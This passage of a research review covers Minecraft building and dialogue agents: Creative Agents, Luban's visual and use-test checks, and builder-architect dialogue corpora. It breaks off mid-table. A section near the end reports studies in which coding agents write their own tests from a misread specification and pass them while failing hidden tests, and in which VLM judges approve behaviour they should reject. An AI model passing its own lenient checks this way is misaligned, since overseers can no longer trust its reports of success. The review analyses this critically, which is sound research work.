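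Most of the steep fall after two hops could come from having more chances to fail, rather than from models being unable to infer the missing steps. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 57% of milestones in two-hop scenes, 55% in three-hop scenes and 53% in four-hop scenes. If an agent has a 55% chance of reaching each milestone and needs them all, it will complete about 30% of two-hop scenes and 9% of four-hop scenes, close to the actual results. Claude's drop from 78% of milestones in one-hop scenes to 57% in two-hop scenes is more likely to reflect the difficulty of hidden steps, but GPT-5.4's milestone rate was no lower in scenes with several hops (43%) than in those with one (40%).

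A direct test would run the same scenes with every step written out, but the study doesn't include one. Some of its instructions also state many of the steps. In one of the two published examples, the instruction is to mine coal and then trade with a villager for a helmet. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to collect the coal, wandered off and got lost.

That was typical. When people examined the milestones this model had missed, navigation was the most common problem, and misidentifying the goal accounted for only about 10%. Ju and colleagues also conclude that models perceive better than they reason, but their scores can't establish this because a completed milestone earns credit for every capability it requires. When a model misses a milestone, the separate scores don't show which capability failed.

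More time would probably not have helped much. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a scene with several hops, it took 107 steps on average, or about 11 seconds of play.

MineExplorer specifies the goal and leaves the agent to work out how to reach it. The agent has to discover that it needs a tool, for example, but never has to decide what a good result would be. MineExplorer checks building tasks by counting blocks of a given type inside a box, so a heap of planks could pass as a wall.

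## Creative Agents: imagining the building before placing blocks

In *Creative Agents*, Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier agents couldn't build a palace on request because they couldn't turn an abstract instruction into a concrete goal or plan the hundreds of block placements that such a goal requires. They propose having one model imagine the finished building and another build it. The paper appeared as a preprint in December 2023 and at a conference in 2025, and its results are for OpenAI's 2023 models.

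### Who decides what

Zhang and colleagues split the policy P(a|s,l), the probability of an action given the state and the instruction, into two parts:

P(a|s,l) = Σ<sub>g</sub> I(g|l) · π(a|s,g,l).

Here *g* is an imagined outcome, in words or as a picture. The *imaginator* I gives a probability to each outcome the instruction could mean, and the *controller* π chooses actions to produce one of them. For a sandstone palace, the imaginator handles uncertainty about the design, such as whether the palace has a dome or towers. The controller handles only uncertainty about how to build it, such as where to stand and which block to place next.

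Suppose the imaginator gives a domed palace a probability of 0.6 and a palace with corner towers 0.4. If the controller places the next block in a corner with probability 0.1 for the dome and 0.9 for the towers, the overall probability of a corner block is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. An agent that drew a new design before every block would have the same probability, but it would build parts of both palaces. The agents in the paper choose one design at the start and keep it.

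STEVE-1 has a similar split, since its prior turns a sentence into a likely video embedding before the policy acts. But that embedding represents 16 frames of play, while *g* represents a whole building. Other researchers, including Zhao, Zhang and colleagues in *RIG*, use "imagination" to mean predicting what might follow from an action.

The imaginator in the formula depends only on the instruction, not on the state of the game, so the design can't adapt to the site. This would be a problem for BASALT's house task, where the new house has to match the village. It mattered less in Creative Agents because the published prompt puts the agent on grass at a height of −60, which is ground level in Minecraft's completely flat world.

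### Four agents

Zhang and colleagues built three agents with an imaginator and one without, for comparison.

| Agent | What it imagines | How it builds |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla GPT-4 | Nothing | GPT-4 writes a Mineflayer program from the instruction |
| CoT+GPT-4 | A written description | GPT-4 writes a program from its description |
| Diffusion+GPT-4V | A picture | GPT-4V writes a program from the picture |
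| Diffusion+BC | A picture | Trained networks turn the picture into a blueprint and place the blocks |

CoT stands for chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. GPT-4V is the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. BC stands for behaviour cloning.

### A description in words

In CoT+GPT-4, GPT-4 answers five questions before it writes any code. The answers describe the building in detail and give its materials, probable size, components (such as doors and floors), and any special features (such as a garden or a tower). GPT-4 then writes the program in the same conversation, so it can refer back to its answers. The coding prompt is modeled on Voyager's.

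With the question about size, Zhang and colleagues recommend a length, width and height of no more than 12, because the agent has only 2,304 blocks (36 inventory slots of 64 each). A solid cube of that size needs 1,728 blocks, but a hollow cube 20 blocks wide, with walls, floor and roof one block thick, needs only 2,168. The advice therefore makes buildings smaller than the inventory requires.

The agents play in survival mode, and the paper presents them as the first to create diverse buildings there. They have to walk and climb, but they don't have to gather materials. GPT-4 is told in its prompt that it has enough blocks and must not check the inventory.

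Zhang and colleagues publish the description that GPT-4 wrote for "A modern-style building in Minecraft built of quartz_block, glass, and lantern." The building is about ten blocks long, wide and high, with large windows and an open-plan interior. It also has a small zen garden, a central courtyard, a roof terrace with a staircase, and an infinity pool on the roof. These features are reasonable for a modern building, but they are a lot to fit into ten blocks.

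According to Zhang and colleagues, this agent's descriptions included gardens, towers and swimming pools, but the code GPT-4 wrote never built them. GPT-4 could evidently interpret the instruction, but it failed to turn its description into coordinates.

### A picture

The other imaginator is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left. Zhang and colleagues further trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public model, on 14,180 pictures of buildings from CraftAssist, an earlier project on Minecraft assistants. Another model, Emu, wrote the captions.

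In Diffusion+GPT-4V, GPT-4V looks at the picture and answers similar questions about it before writing a program. For the same modern building, the diffusion model drew a white stepped pyramid. GPT-4V described it as a ziggurat about 20 blocks wide and 12 high, with some leaves, and noted that no door was visible. The instruction had not asked for a pyramid or leaves.

Zhang and colleagues found that the text imaginator's descriptions always included doors, windows and a roof. With the image imaginator, GPT-4V's plan included only what was visible in the picture, so it left out the door if the picture didn't show one. Mistakes in the picture also carried over into the building.

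The command that Zhang and colleagues published for running this agent takes a picture but no instruction, and the sample prompt for GPT-4V is to build a house like the one in the image. The picture may therefore have been GPT-4V's only indication that it was supposed to build a pagoda or a fortress.

Even so, GPT-4V mostly ignored background noise in the pictures and picked out the main features of the building, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. The noise was obvious in about half of the test tasks.

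### A volcano built of ice

Diffusion+BC uses no language model after generating the picture. For example, it processes the test instruction "A huge Minecraft volcano built of ice" as follows.

1. The diffusion model draws a picture of the volcano, 512 pixels wide and high.
2. A network called Pix2Vox++ estimates the volcano's shape in three dimensions. Its output is a grid of 32 × 32 × 32 cells, or *voxels*, each with a probability that it is filled and a colour.
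3. For each filled cell, the agent chooses the Minecraft block with the most similar colour. This gives it a blueprint.
4. A second network, the behaviour-cloning policy, compares the blueprint with what the agent has built so far and chooses where the next block should go.
5. A path-finding program walks the agent to a spot within reach and places the block. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the policy chooses to stop.

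The policy chooses among 32,769 options at each step, one for each cell and one for stopping. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 6 million recorded placements, and trained Pix2Vox++ on about a million pictures paired with the correct voxels. Placing a block, including walking to the spot, is a single action, whereas VPT and STEVE-1 had to choose key presses 20 times a second.

This agent can lose several parts of the instruction. A "huge" volcano can measure at most 32 blocks in any direction. Ice is represented only by its colour, so the agent could use pale blue wool instead. The picture shows the volcano from one side, so Pix2Vox++ has to infer the shape of the back and, if the view is from below the rim, the crater. The formula allows the controller to use the instruction *l* as well as the imagined outcome, which could have identified the material as ice, but this controller receives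 only voxels.

The fourth step may not need a trained network, since a short program could place the blocks layer by layer from the ground up once the blueprint exists. The harder problem for this agent is getting a good blueprint from a single picture.

### Twenty buildings

Zhang and colleagues tested all four agents on 20 instructions, each combining the name of a building with randomly chosen features. The instructions include "A sandstone palace in Minecraft with intricate details and towering minarets", a snow house shaped like a pyramid, a space station with glass domes, and a cobblestone fortress with a drawbridge.

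These instructions are abstract, but they leave less open than "build a sandstone palace". Each names a material or at least a colour, which a program could have checked. "A yellow concrete Minecraft house with a roof and windows" is nearly a clear instruction. The underwater observatory wasn't under water if it was built on the same flat grass as the house in the sample prompt.

The researchers took a screenshot of each building, and GPT-4V judged it in two ways. In the first, it saw two buildings for the same instruction and chose the better one. Zhang and colleagues converted these choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If agents A and B have ratings *R<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>*, the expected score for A is

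E<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

Two agents with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and an agent rated 100 points higher than its opponent has an expected score of 0.64. After each comparison, A's rating changes by K(S − E<sub>A</sub>), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* scales the change. An unexpected win therefore raises the rating more than an expected one.

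In the second method, GPT-4V rated one building at a time, with separate scores out of ten for correctness, complexity, quality and functionality. The overall score is the sum of the four.

These criteria don't suit every building. Complexity favours large, elaborate structures, so a small forest cottage may score lower even if it matches the instruction. The judging prompt defines functionality as having the structures a house needs, such as rooms and entrances, which a volcano doesn't need.

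GPT-4V rated Diffusion+GPT-4V highest, followed by CoT+GPT-4, Diffusion+BC and Vanilla GPT-4. Comparing CoT+GPT-4 with Vanilla GPT-4 gives the clearest evidence for imagining first, since both use GPT-4 to write the code. Adding the five questions greatly improved all four scores.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a controller with vision is slightly better than one without, because Diffusion+GPT-4V scored a little higher than CoT+GPT-4 on every measure except functionality, where they tied. But the agents also use different imaginators, so either difference could explain the higher scores.

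### How far GPT-4V agreed with people

To check GPT-4V's judgments, Zhang and colleagues had 49 people answer the same questions about the buildings. They took the majority's choice for each pair and averaged the scores after adjusting for how generous each person was. The table shows how often GPT-4V and the human evaluators agreed on which of two buildings was better.

| Basis of the comparison | Question | Agreement |
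|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | Which building is better? | 62.5% |
| Overall score | The four scores together | 67% |
| Correctness | Does it match the instruction? | 68% |
| Complexity | Is it large and complex? | 71% |
| Quality | Does it look good? | 62% |
| Functionality | Does it have rooms and entrances? | 52% |

Random guessing would agree with people about half the time. Four agents form six pairs, and comparing each pair on 20 instructions gives 120 comparisons, so 62.5% agreement is probably 75 out of 120. That is better than chance, but the 95% range is wide, about 54% to 71% if we treat the comparisons as independent. The 52% agreement on functionality is indistinguishable from guessing, perhaps because a screenshot of the outside doesn't show whether a building has any rooms.

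The VLM judge, which Zhang and colleagues call reliable, is not very reliable for comparing single buildings. When GPT-4V picks the better of two palaces, it agrees with most people about five times in eight, while a coin flip would agree half the time. The judge is more useful for comparing agents, because some of its errors cancel out over 20 buildings. Both the judge and the human evaluators ranked Diffusion+GPT-4V first and CoT+GPT-4 second. Two random rankings of four agents would have the same top two in the same order only one time in 12.

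The human evaluators, however, reversed the last two places and rated Diffusion+BC below Vanilla GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues describe the gap as small, but it affects one of their main conclusions, that all three agents with an imaginator beat the one without. For Diffusion+BC, this is true only when GPT-4V is the judge.

The 62.5% isn't comparable to the 91.5% reported for MCU's judge, because MCU counted only pairs with a clear winner, while Zhang and colleagues seem to have kept the close calls. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), a study of pictures composed by language models, shows how much the choice of pairs can matter. Its two VLM judges matched a single person's choice 74.8% and 71.3% of the time. On pairs where two people agreed and the judge also had a preference, the figures rose to 82.4% and 76.7%. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their 49 evaluators agreed with one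 another, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement with GPT-4V comes from buildings that were about equally good.

VLM judges have probably improved since 2023, although the evidence comes from generated pictures rather than Minecraft buildings. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the majority of human raters on about 85% of 5,924 checklist decisions. This may be partly because a checklist question is narrower than asking which of two palaces is better. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that when rating whether a picture fitted the request, a VLM agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but it was too lenient about visible defects such as misaligned layouts. In Minecraft, a judge with the same weakness could overlook a hole in a palace wall.

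*GenArena* (2026) found that VLMs agree with people more often when they compare two results than when they score each one separately. GPT-4V agreed with people slightly less often when it compared buildings directly (62.5%) than when it scored them separately (67%), but the difference is only about five comparisons out of 120.

### What went wrong with the buildings

The buildings were mostly simple, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and many were boxes. GPT-4 and GPT-4V tended to write one loop for each wall. A loop that repeats the same placement while increasing the coordinates produces a flat rectangle, and four rectangles make a box. The researchers attribute the simplicity to the limited range of Mineflayer functions, but the prompt may have been a bigger cause, since it included an instruction to build different walls with different loops. Mineflayer's function for placing a block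 accepts any coordinates, so a program could have made a dome of radius *r* by placing a block wherever √(x² + y² + z²) is within half a block of *r*.

Some houses were solid all the way through. Zhang and colleagues explain that the diffusion model's pictures show a complete building from outside, and GPT-4V was poor at inferring the interior. Their prompt probably contributed too. Its only example program, "buildHouse", fills a cube five blocks wide with 125 oak planks, leaving no room inside.

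Newer models are still worse at making things that work than things that look right. *LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 systems on designing real-world objects, such as a wheelchair, from a name and a picture. The leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored nearly perfectly on structural soundness and did well on design, but were worse at including all the working parts and making them move correctly. They did better when the prompt described the parts and what each was for. A picture alone evidently left out information the models could use, as it had for GPT-4V's houses.

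Other buildings had holes in their walls. Mineflayer's path-finder breaks blocks when it can't find a way around them, so an agent walking to place one block could destroy several it had already placed. Even a correct program could therefore produce a damaged building, and the risk grows with the number of blocks because each placement may require another walk.

In Diffusion+BC, Pix2Vox++ often lost the basic structure of a building and produced what Zhang and colleagues call "a mess", with some blocks floating in the air. A Minecraft player can place a block only against another block, so the agent couldn't put the floating ones where the blueprint showed them. The agent also used wrong materials because it matched blocks by colour. Unlike GPT-4V, it couldn't ignore background noise in a picture, and its results varied more from task to task.

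In a later paper, *APT*, Chen and Gao (2024) had GPT models write the blueprint directly instead of reconstructing it from a diffusion model's picture. Their agent also began to build scaffolding, which they hadn't expected.

The code-writing agents could have repaired some of the damage by checking each planned position at the end and replacing any missing blocks. But Zhang and colleagues restarted the conversation only if the program stopped with an error, so an agent whose program ran to the end was finished even if its house had no door.

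## Luban: checking a design by looking at it and using it

The agents in *Creative Agents* never checked their finished buildings. In *Luban*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue that agents struggle with abstract goals because they lack this step. An agent mining diamonds can count the diamonds in its inventory to track its progress and change its plan. An agent told to "build a house" has no such count. Even with a fairly specific criterion, such as that players can enter through the door, the agent must work out which action would test it and at which coordinates. Their agent, Luban, writes and carries out such tests on its own buildings. It uses GPT-4V throughout, so its results reflect what a 2023 model could do.

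### Designing the parts

Luban's instructions include both text and pictures. In one task, the text describes a simple ancient Chinese house no larger than 10 by 10 blocks, with a door a player can enter through. Several pictures, made with a commercial text-to-3D service, show an example of such a house from different sides.

GPT-4V first divides the house into parts and describes the size and position of each. It then writes a short Python program for each part, using a simplified library for computer-aided design (CAD). Every part starts as a flat rectangular panel. The program can cut a rectangular hole in the panel, fill a hole (for example, with glass to make a window), or raise a smaller block from the panel's surface. It can make a roof by stacking smaller and smaller blocks. A final program assembles the parts by setting each one's position and direction. Guo and colleagues chose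 CAD because models that directly generate 3D shapes produce rich detail but inaccurate dimensions.

GPT-4V also attaches notes to the parts. Some describe the material and its appearance. Others describe what a part must do, such as let a player walk through the door, and whether testing this requires the game.

### Looking at the design

GPT-4V writes several versions of each program. The CAD software draws each version from several sides, and GPT-4V compares the drawings with the instruction *I* and picks one:

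I, (P<sub>1</sub>, …, P<sub>k</sub>) → i.

*P<sub>1</sub>* to *P<sub>k</sub>* are the candidate programs, and *i* is the number of the one GPT-4V picks. If none is good enough, it can request a new set. Guo and colleagues call this *visual verification*, and Luban does it once for the parts and again for the assembled house. This check can catch a missing wall or a roof that faces the wrong way before the agent places any blocks. GPT-4V only has to choose between designs here, not explain what is wrong with them.

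### Using the building

GPT-4V then turns the chosen design into a Mineflayer program that places the blocks. The researchers supplied the building's position and assumed that placing and digging always worked, so readers can learn little from Luban's results about errors in placing blocks.

Once the house is built, GPT-4V turns the notes about function into short programs that act in the game and return 1 for success or 0 for failure. To test a door, for example, the agent tries to move from outside the house to inside. Guo and colleagues call this *pragmatic verification*. Unlike Voyager's text-only self-check, it tests the building itself. GPT-4V then uses the test results, the instruction and an image from the game to write suggestions for the next design.

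In the published example, Luban's first Chinese house had a door that didn't start at ground level. This is an easy mistake with the CAD library, which positions a hole relative to the centre of its panel. If a wall is five blocks high, a two-block-high door must be centred 1.5 blocks below the middle to reach the ground. If GPT-4V centres it only 0.5 blocks below, one block of wall remains under the door. A drawing of the first house still shows a door, and the visual check passed the design. The design then failed the test in the game, and Luban's second house had a working door.

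However, the instruction already listed the size and position of the door as the "key design parameters", with advice to adjust them if the player couldn't get in. GPT-4V still had to turn the requirement into coordinates, which is the gap Guo and colleagues set out to close. But it didn't have to come up with the requirement or work out what to change when the test failed. The instructions for the other tasks include similar advice, such as lengthening the bridge if it doesn't span the river.

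### Five buildings

Guo and colleagues compared Luban with Creative Agents and two versions of Voyager on five tasks. Each agent made three buildings per task. The table shows the buildings' pass rates, in percent, on tests that Luban wrote. The researchers first adjusted details of the tests, such as the start and end of a walk, to fit each building.

| Task | What the building has to do | Luban | Creative Agents | Voyager (GPT-4) | Voyager (GPT-3.5) |
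|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow tower | Let a player climb an outside ladder to the top, above a given column | 100 | 33 | 100 | 67 |
| Bridge | Let players cross a river | 100 | 22 | 33 | 22 |
| Chinese house | Let a player in through a door | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stairs | Let players climb a cliff | 100 | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Two-storey house | Let a player into the ground floor through a door | 100 | 33 | 0 | 0 |

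This comparison favours Luban because it had revised its buildings in response to these same tests, which the other agents had never seen. The requirements are also modest. The instruction for the two-storey house advised against making an interior floor, so a building with no usable upstairs could pass.

Ratings from human evaluators are better evidence. Fifteen people, nine of whom had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, watched eight-second videos of the buildings from several angles and scored them from 1 to 5. Luban averaged 4.44 for whether the building itself worked and 4.50 for whether it did its job in its surroundings. Its scores for appearance were 1.84 to 3.18 points higher than the other agents' scores. The evaluators preferred Luban's building in 98% to 100% of direct comparisons, depending on the task. Its Elo rating was 2,096, compared with 1,572 for Creative Agents, 1,278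 for Voyager with GPT-4 and 1,054 for Voyager with GPT-3.5.

Some of Luban's lead may come from seeing the example images. Evaluators scored appearance partly by how well a building matched those images, and Voyager's text-only models couldn't see them. But Creative Agents also used GPT-4V, which accepts images, and Luban beat it just as clearly.

The evaluators' scores for function also rose with the pass rate. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the buildings in the same order, was between 0.63 and 0.89 on the five tasks. Guo and colleagues conclude that the tests reflect human judgment. The tests do separate good buildings from bad ones, but each correlation covers only 12 buildings, and Luban's three were mostly far better than the rest, which makes a high correlation easy to get. The evaluators also judged function from a video and never tried the doors themselves.

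### Removing each check

Guo and colleagues then removed the checks, separately and together. Without the visual check, Luban picked at random from the candidate designs. The next table gives the pass rates in percent and the Elo ratings from a separate set of human comparisons.

| Task | Both checks | Visual check only | Use tests only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow tower | 100 | 67 | 0 | 0 |
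| Bridge | 100 | 100 | 56 | 56 |
| Chinese house | 100 | 33 | 33 | 67 |
| Stairs | 100 | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Two-storey house | 100 | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Elo rating | 1,979 | 1,753 | 1,129 | 1,138 |

Removing the visual check lowered Luban's Elo rating by 850 points, while removing the use tests lowered it by 226. The use tests raised the rating only when the visual check was also present. Guo and colleagues reason that there is little point in testing the door of a wrongly assembled house. Each task had only three buildings, so a single failure changes a pass rate by 33 percentage points, and differences on individual tasks mean little.

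Evaluators also didn't always prefer the buildings that worked. For the Chinese house, Luban with both checks won 83% of its comparisons with the other three versions. Luban without use tests won 81%, although only a third of that version's houses had passed. The evaluators may have cared more about the roof than the door, or the fault may have been hard to spot in a short video.

Guo and colleagues also tried Luban's designs outside Minecraft. They 3D-printed the parts of a Chinese house and a bridge, and a robot arm assembled them at the coordinates Luban had planned. The demonstration shows the designs were precise enough to assemble. They left physical versions of Luban's use tests to future work and reported no success rate.

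### How far feedback explains the failures

These experiments show that checking helped GPT-4V in 2024, but not that a lack of feedback was the main obstacle, because every version of Luban also received the functional requirements in writing.

*LMBuild*, an October 2026 study of models designing real-world objects, tested feedback and written requirements separately. After each round, Liu and colleagues gave the model drawings of its object from six sides and a report on faults such as collisions, loose parts and missing functions. Three rounds of this raised scores by only about 2% overall. Adding explicit requirements to the prompt helped much more, improving the completeness of the working parts by 10.3 points and the object's operation in simulation by 12.0 points. However, the models could already inspect their work during the first round, so the 2% gain reflects only the value of extra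 feedback.

Tests with redstone circuits in Minecraft support the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues let agents press the button and see what the lamps did up to 50 times per task, which is about as direct a test of use as the game allows. Even so, hints about what to investigate, such as the direction in which a signal flows, doubled Gemini 3 Pro's success rate from 26.0% to 52.5% without giving away the answers. In one failed circuit for 32 lamps, components facing the wrong way cut off 24 of them. The agent could see that lamps stayed dark but couldn't tell why from that alone.

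Use tests can't measure a building's appearance, either. Luban assesses appearance in the visual check, where GPT-4V compares its own designs with its own reading of the request.

### When the builder writes the test

Suppose somebody asks Luban for a house that keeps monsters out. GPT-4V might interpret this as a house with walls and an open doorway, build one, and test it by walking in. The test would pass even though a zombie could also walk in. To write a test that catches this mistake, the agent would need to have understood the request correctly.

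*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the same problem in software. A coding agent interprets a specification *S* as *Ŝ*, then derives both the program and the tests from *Ŝ*. If *Ŝ* differs from *S*, the program can pass the tests even though both are wrong.

Guo and colleagues don't discuss this. They list other limitations: Luban has no memory, so it can't carry lessons from one task to the next, and GPT-4V was expensive and not capable enough for finer structures. Their tasks were unlikely to reveal the problem because people had written the requirements.

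Later studies have measured it in code and text, though not in Minecraft buildings. *TDD-Agent* (2026) examined an agent that writes tests and then revises its code until they pass. In most of its failures, the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's hidden ones. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, extend their own software in stages without outside feedback. After failing a stage, the agents went through the next one without noticing the earlier error 94.9% of the time. Neither result separates misread requests from tests that were merely incomplete. In Sion and April's own experiment, the agent understood the specification and wrote correct programs, but its tests missed many of the faults that the researchers then planted.

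*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement for abstract requests. Models chose the better of two written answers, using criteria written either by the model or by people. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the human preference on 60.4% of pairs with its own criteria and 82.5% with human ones. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 54.6% and 82.9%. The researchers had selected pairs that tend to mislead judges, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests. One example is a question about what $120,000 in savings would grow to in 30 years, with no interest rate given. The human criteria required asking for the rate, but the model wrote criteria about the arithmetic and approved an answer that assumed 3%. A Minecraft agent would make much the same mistake if it guessed what kind of palace somebody wanted and then checked only how well the walls were built.

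Visual checks can also be too lenient. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) tested vision-language models as judges of agents in web browsing, computer use and robotics, and found that models from more than 13 families tended to approve behaviour they should have rejected. This may affect Luban less when it chooses between designs than when it decides whether any of them is good enough.

Better criteria can come from outside the builder. Sion and April found that a second agent, which started afresh from the specification, caught more of the planted faults than the builder's tests did. Using a model from another company didn't help further. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives criteria from tens of thousands of human choices between answers. With these, the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% using its own criteria and 83.1% using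 human ones. *MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) gives Minecraft agents underspecified building briefs but scores the results by fixed rules, so an agent can't pass by setting itself an easy test.

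## Builders that can ask: dialogue as a way to settle an unclear instruction

Luban and the agents in *Creative Agents* guess what the user wants and build it, whereas a human builder who isn't sure can ask. Researchers have studied such dialogue in Minecraft since 2019, first by recording pairs of people and later by giving language models the same job. A builder can learn a missing colour or position in seconds by asking. Asking helps less when the request is for a palace, partly because the user may not know the answer either.

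### An architect and a builder

In *Collaborative Dialogue in Minecraft*, Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier (2019) had 40 volunteers play a building game in pairs. Only the architect sees the target structure, only the builder can place blocks, and the two communicate only by typing. The builder has 120 blocks in six colours and a space 11 blocks wide, 11 long and 9 high. The task is complete when the building matches the target, regardless of where it stands in that space or which way it faces.

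The resulting Minecraft Dialogue Corpus contains 509 games with 150 different targets. The targets have between 6 and 68 blocks, with an average of 23.5. An average game took eight and a half minutes and 30.7 messages, of which the builder wrote 8.2. The players built every target.

In one game, the architect asks for "a yellow 6", meaning the digit. The instruction gives the colour and shape but not the place, so the builder asks where the 6 starts. The architect answers that it goes behind the 7, as seen from where the builder is standing. This settles where to build, but the builder still misplaces the blocks at first, and the architect has to correct the 6.

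### When people ask

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examines what prompts such questions in 100 of these games. Builders or architects asked for clarification in 77% of the games and for confirmation in 75%. But they hardly ever asked about ambiguous references, which are words like "that" or "the red end" when they could refer to more than one thing. Of the 40 the researchers found, only one had a clarification question near it. Many were harmless, as when an architect wrote "that's perfect" without saying what was.

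Builders asked about details they needed, such as the colour of the next blocks or whether a line should be diagonal. Some spotted a pattern and asked whether they should repeat it, which saved the architect from describing it again. Very often they built something first and then asked, "like that?"

Builders sometimes lost time by guessing. One architect wanted "the same thing on the other side", and the builder guessed what that meant and later had to redo much of the work. A language model given the same conversation responded with a question about whether to mirror the blocks across the middle of the grid.

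The models in this study asked about ambiguous references more often than people did, though still not often. For 16 ambiguous references to places or objects in the game, Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question five times, the most of any model, while the human builders never did. The prompt required the models to ask if an instruction might be unclear. No model built something first and then checked it by asking "like that?"

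Madge and colleagues tested the models only at points where a person had asked something or the wording was ambiguous, so the results can't show whether the models would also have asked the architect needless questions about clear instructions. They also didn't measure whether the answers led to better buildings.

### Predicting the builder's next actions

*Learning to execute instructions in a Minecraft dialogue* (Jayannavar, Narayan-Chen and Hockenmaier, 2020) turned the corpus into a test called builder action prediction. A model receives the game so far, including the conversation, and predicts which blocks the human builder placed or removed next. In each of the building space's 1,089 cells, the model can place a block in one of six colours or remove an existing block, which makes 7,623 possible actions.

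The score is an F1, as in the tests of MineCLIP. It compares the overall change that the model and the human made, so it ignores blocks that either of them placed and then removed, such as temporary supports. If *M* is the model's set of remaining actions and *H* is the human's, then

F1 = 2|M ∩ H| / (|M| + |H|).

The bars stand for the number of actions in a set, and *M* ∩ *H* is the set of actions the model and the human share. Two actions count as the same only if their colour and cell match. In one example, the architect asks for a blue copy of a red ring, which takes five blocks. A model that puts four in the right cells and one in the wrong cell scores 0.8.

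*BAP v2* (Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues, 2025) made this test fairer. When the space is empty, an instruction such as "place a red block on the ground" has many correct answers. For the 84 test items of this kind, the new scoring method moves and turns the model's structure to match the human's as closely as possible before comparing the two.

They also removed 418 of the original 1,616 test items because it was unclear what the builder should do next. For example, the architect might have asked for a rectangle without giving its size or colour. Removing these items makes sense for measuring how well models carry out instructions, but it excludes many of the cases in which a good builder would ask a question. The test also covers only moments when the human builder moved blocks, so the model never has to decide whether to build or speak.

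The table shows F1 scores out of 100 on the new test. The middle columns give credit for getting one aspect of the actions right.

| Model | Placing or removing | Colour | Position | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2020) | 65.2 | 62.4 | 27.7 | 27.3 |
| Nebula (2024) | 80.4 | 79.2 | 47.7 | 47.0 |
| Llama-CRAFTS (2025) | 82.4 | 81.2 | 53.8 | 53.0 |

The models usually chose the right kind of block but often put it in the wrong cell. Human annotators had checked that the remaining instructions were clear, so missing information can't explain these errors. Even a builder that asked perfect questions would still need to turn a phrase like "behind the 7" into coordinates.

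Nebula and Llama-CRAFTS are both 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, trained further on the corpus. Llama-CRAFTS also learned from simulated conversations and received the builder's position and direction, which determine what "left" means. Either change alone raised Nebula's score by less than a point, but together they raised it by 5.5. Adding a list of the blocks already in place raised it by another half point. On the old test, GPT-4 scored 39.0 with only examples in its prompt, about the same as Nebula's 39.2. Jayannavar and colleagues report no results for the much stronger general-purpose models of 2026.

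### Language models in both roles

In *Large Language Models as Minecraft Agents*, Madge and Poesio (2024) let language models play either role. As the builder, the model replied with a list of blocks and coordinates and could add a question. When a tester typed "place a block on the ground", GPT-4 asked what colour the block should be and where to put it. The tester replied "red" without giving a location, but this was enough for GPT-4 to continue.

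This is a single example with a deliberately incomplete instruction, and the study didn't count how often GPT-4 asked when it should have. It did measure building, using instructions from IGLU, an earlier competition for builders of this kind. GPT-4 was right 37.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the competition's baseline and 23.9% for Llama 2 70B.

GPT-4, as the architect, could see the target structure and had to describe it to the builder. It gave accurate instructions for simple structures and answered questions about them. With a more complex structure, it struggled to start and revised its instruction each time the builder followed it, until the instruction was correct. Asking questions therefore helps the builder only if the architect can describe the target.

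Later that year, *A LLM Benchmark based on the Minecraft Builder Dialog Agent Task* (Madge and Poesio, 2024) tested Llama 3 70B on the basic operations that architects ask for. Telling the model to reason step by step raised its score from 43% to 77% for placing a block at a described position in the grid, and from 82% to 96% for placing or removing a block next to another. It hardly helped with simple shapes such as rows and towers, where the score rose from 59% to 60%. Without this reasoning, the model often failed to work out one of the three coordinates.

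They also noticed that architects in the corpus rarely got far by naming the object they wanted. When one builder guessed that a structure was a table, the architect replied that they didn't know what it was. Architects who did name an object, such as a bell, nearly always gave block-by-block instructions too. Names worked better for smaller parts, and Narayan-Chen and colleagues found that architects often used terms like "staircase" to save typing. By contrast, an instruction like "build a sandstone palace" contains little more than the object's name.

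### Requests from players

In the corpus, researchers chose the targets. *MineNPC-Task*, published in January 2026, takes its 44 tasks from requests experienced players made to an agent while playing alongside it. The tasks include fetching a pickaxe from a chest, baking bread, and building a simple house with a roof.

The agent splits each request into a few subtasks, 216 in total across all requests. Each subtask follows a template that lists the earlier subtasks it depends on, the details it requires, a question to ask if any are missing, and a test of success. If a player asks for a pickaxe and the chest holds two kinds, the agent is supposed to ask, "Which pickaxe, iron or diamond?" It then saves the answer as a preference for similar requests. It may ask only one question at this point, and its planning prompt tells it to avoid unnecessary ones.

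The agent acts through Mineflayer and may not use administrator commands or search beyond the part of the world that the game has loaded around it. The study uses this limit to approximate what a player can see, but the loaded area also includes buried ore that would be hidden from a player.

After each subtask, a validator checks the agent's inventory, position, surroundings and recent chat. The study describes its validators as simple and machine-checkable, but in the published prompt a language model does the checking, so the results may be less reliable than those from a few lines of code.

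The only model tested was GPT-4o, from 2024, with eight players. It failed 71 of the 216 subtasks, or 33%. The study sorts 52 of the failures by type:

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
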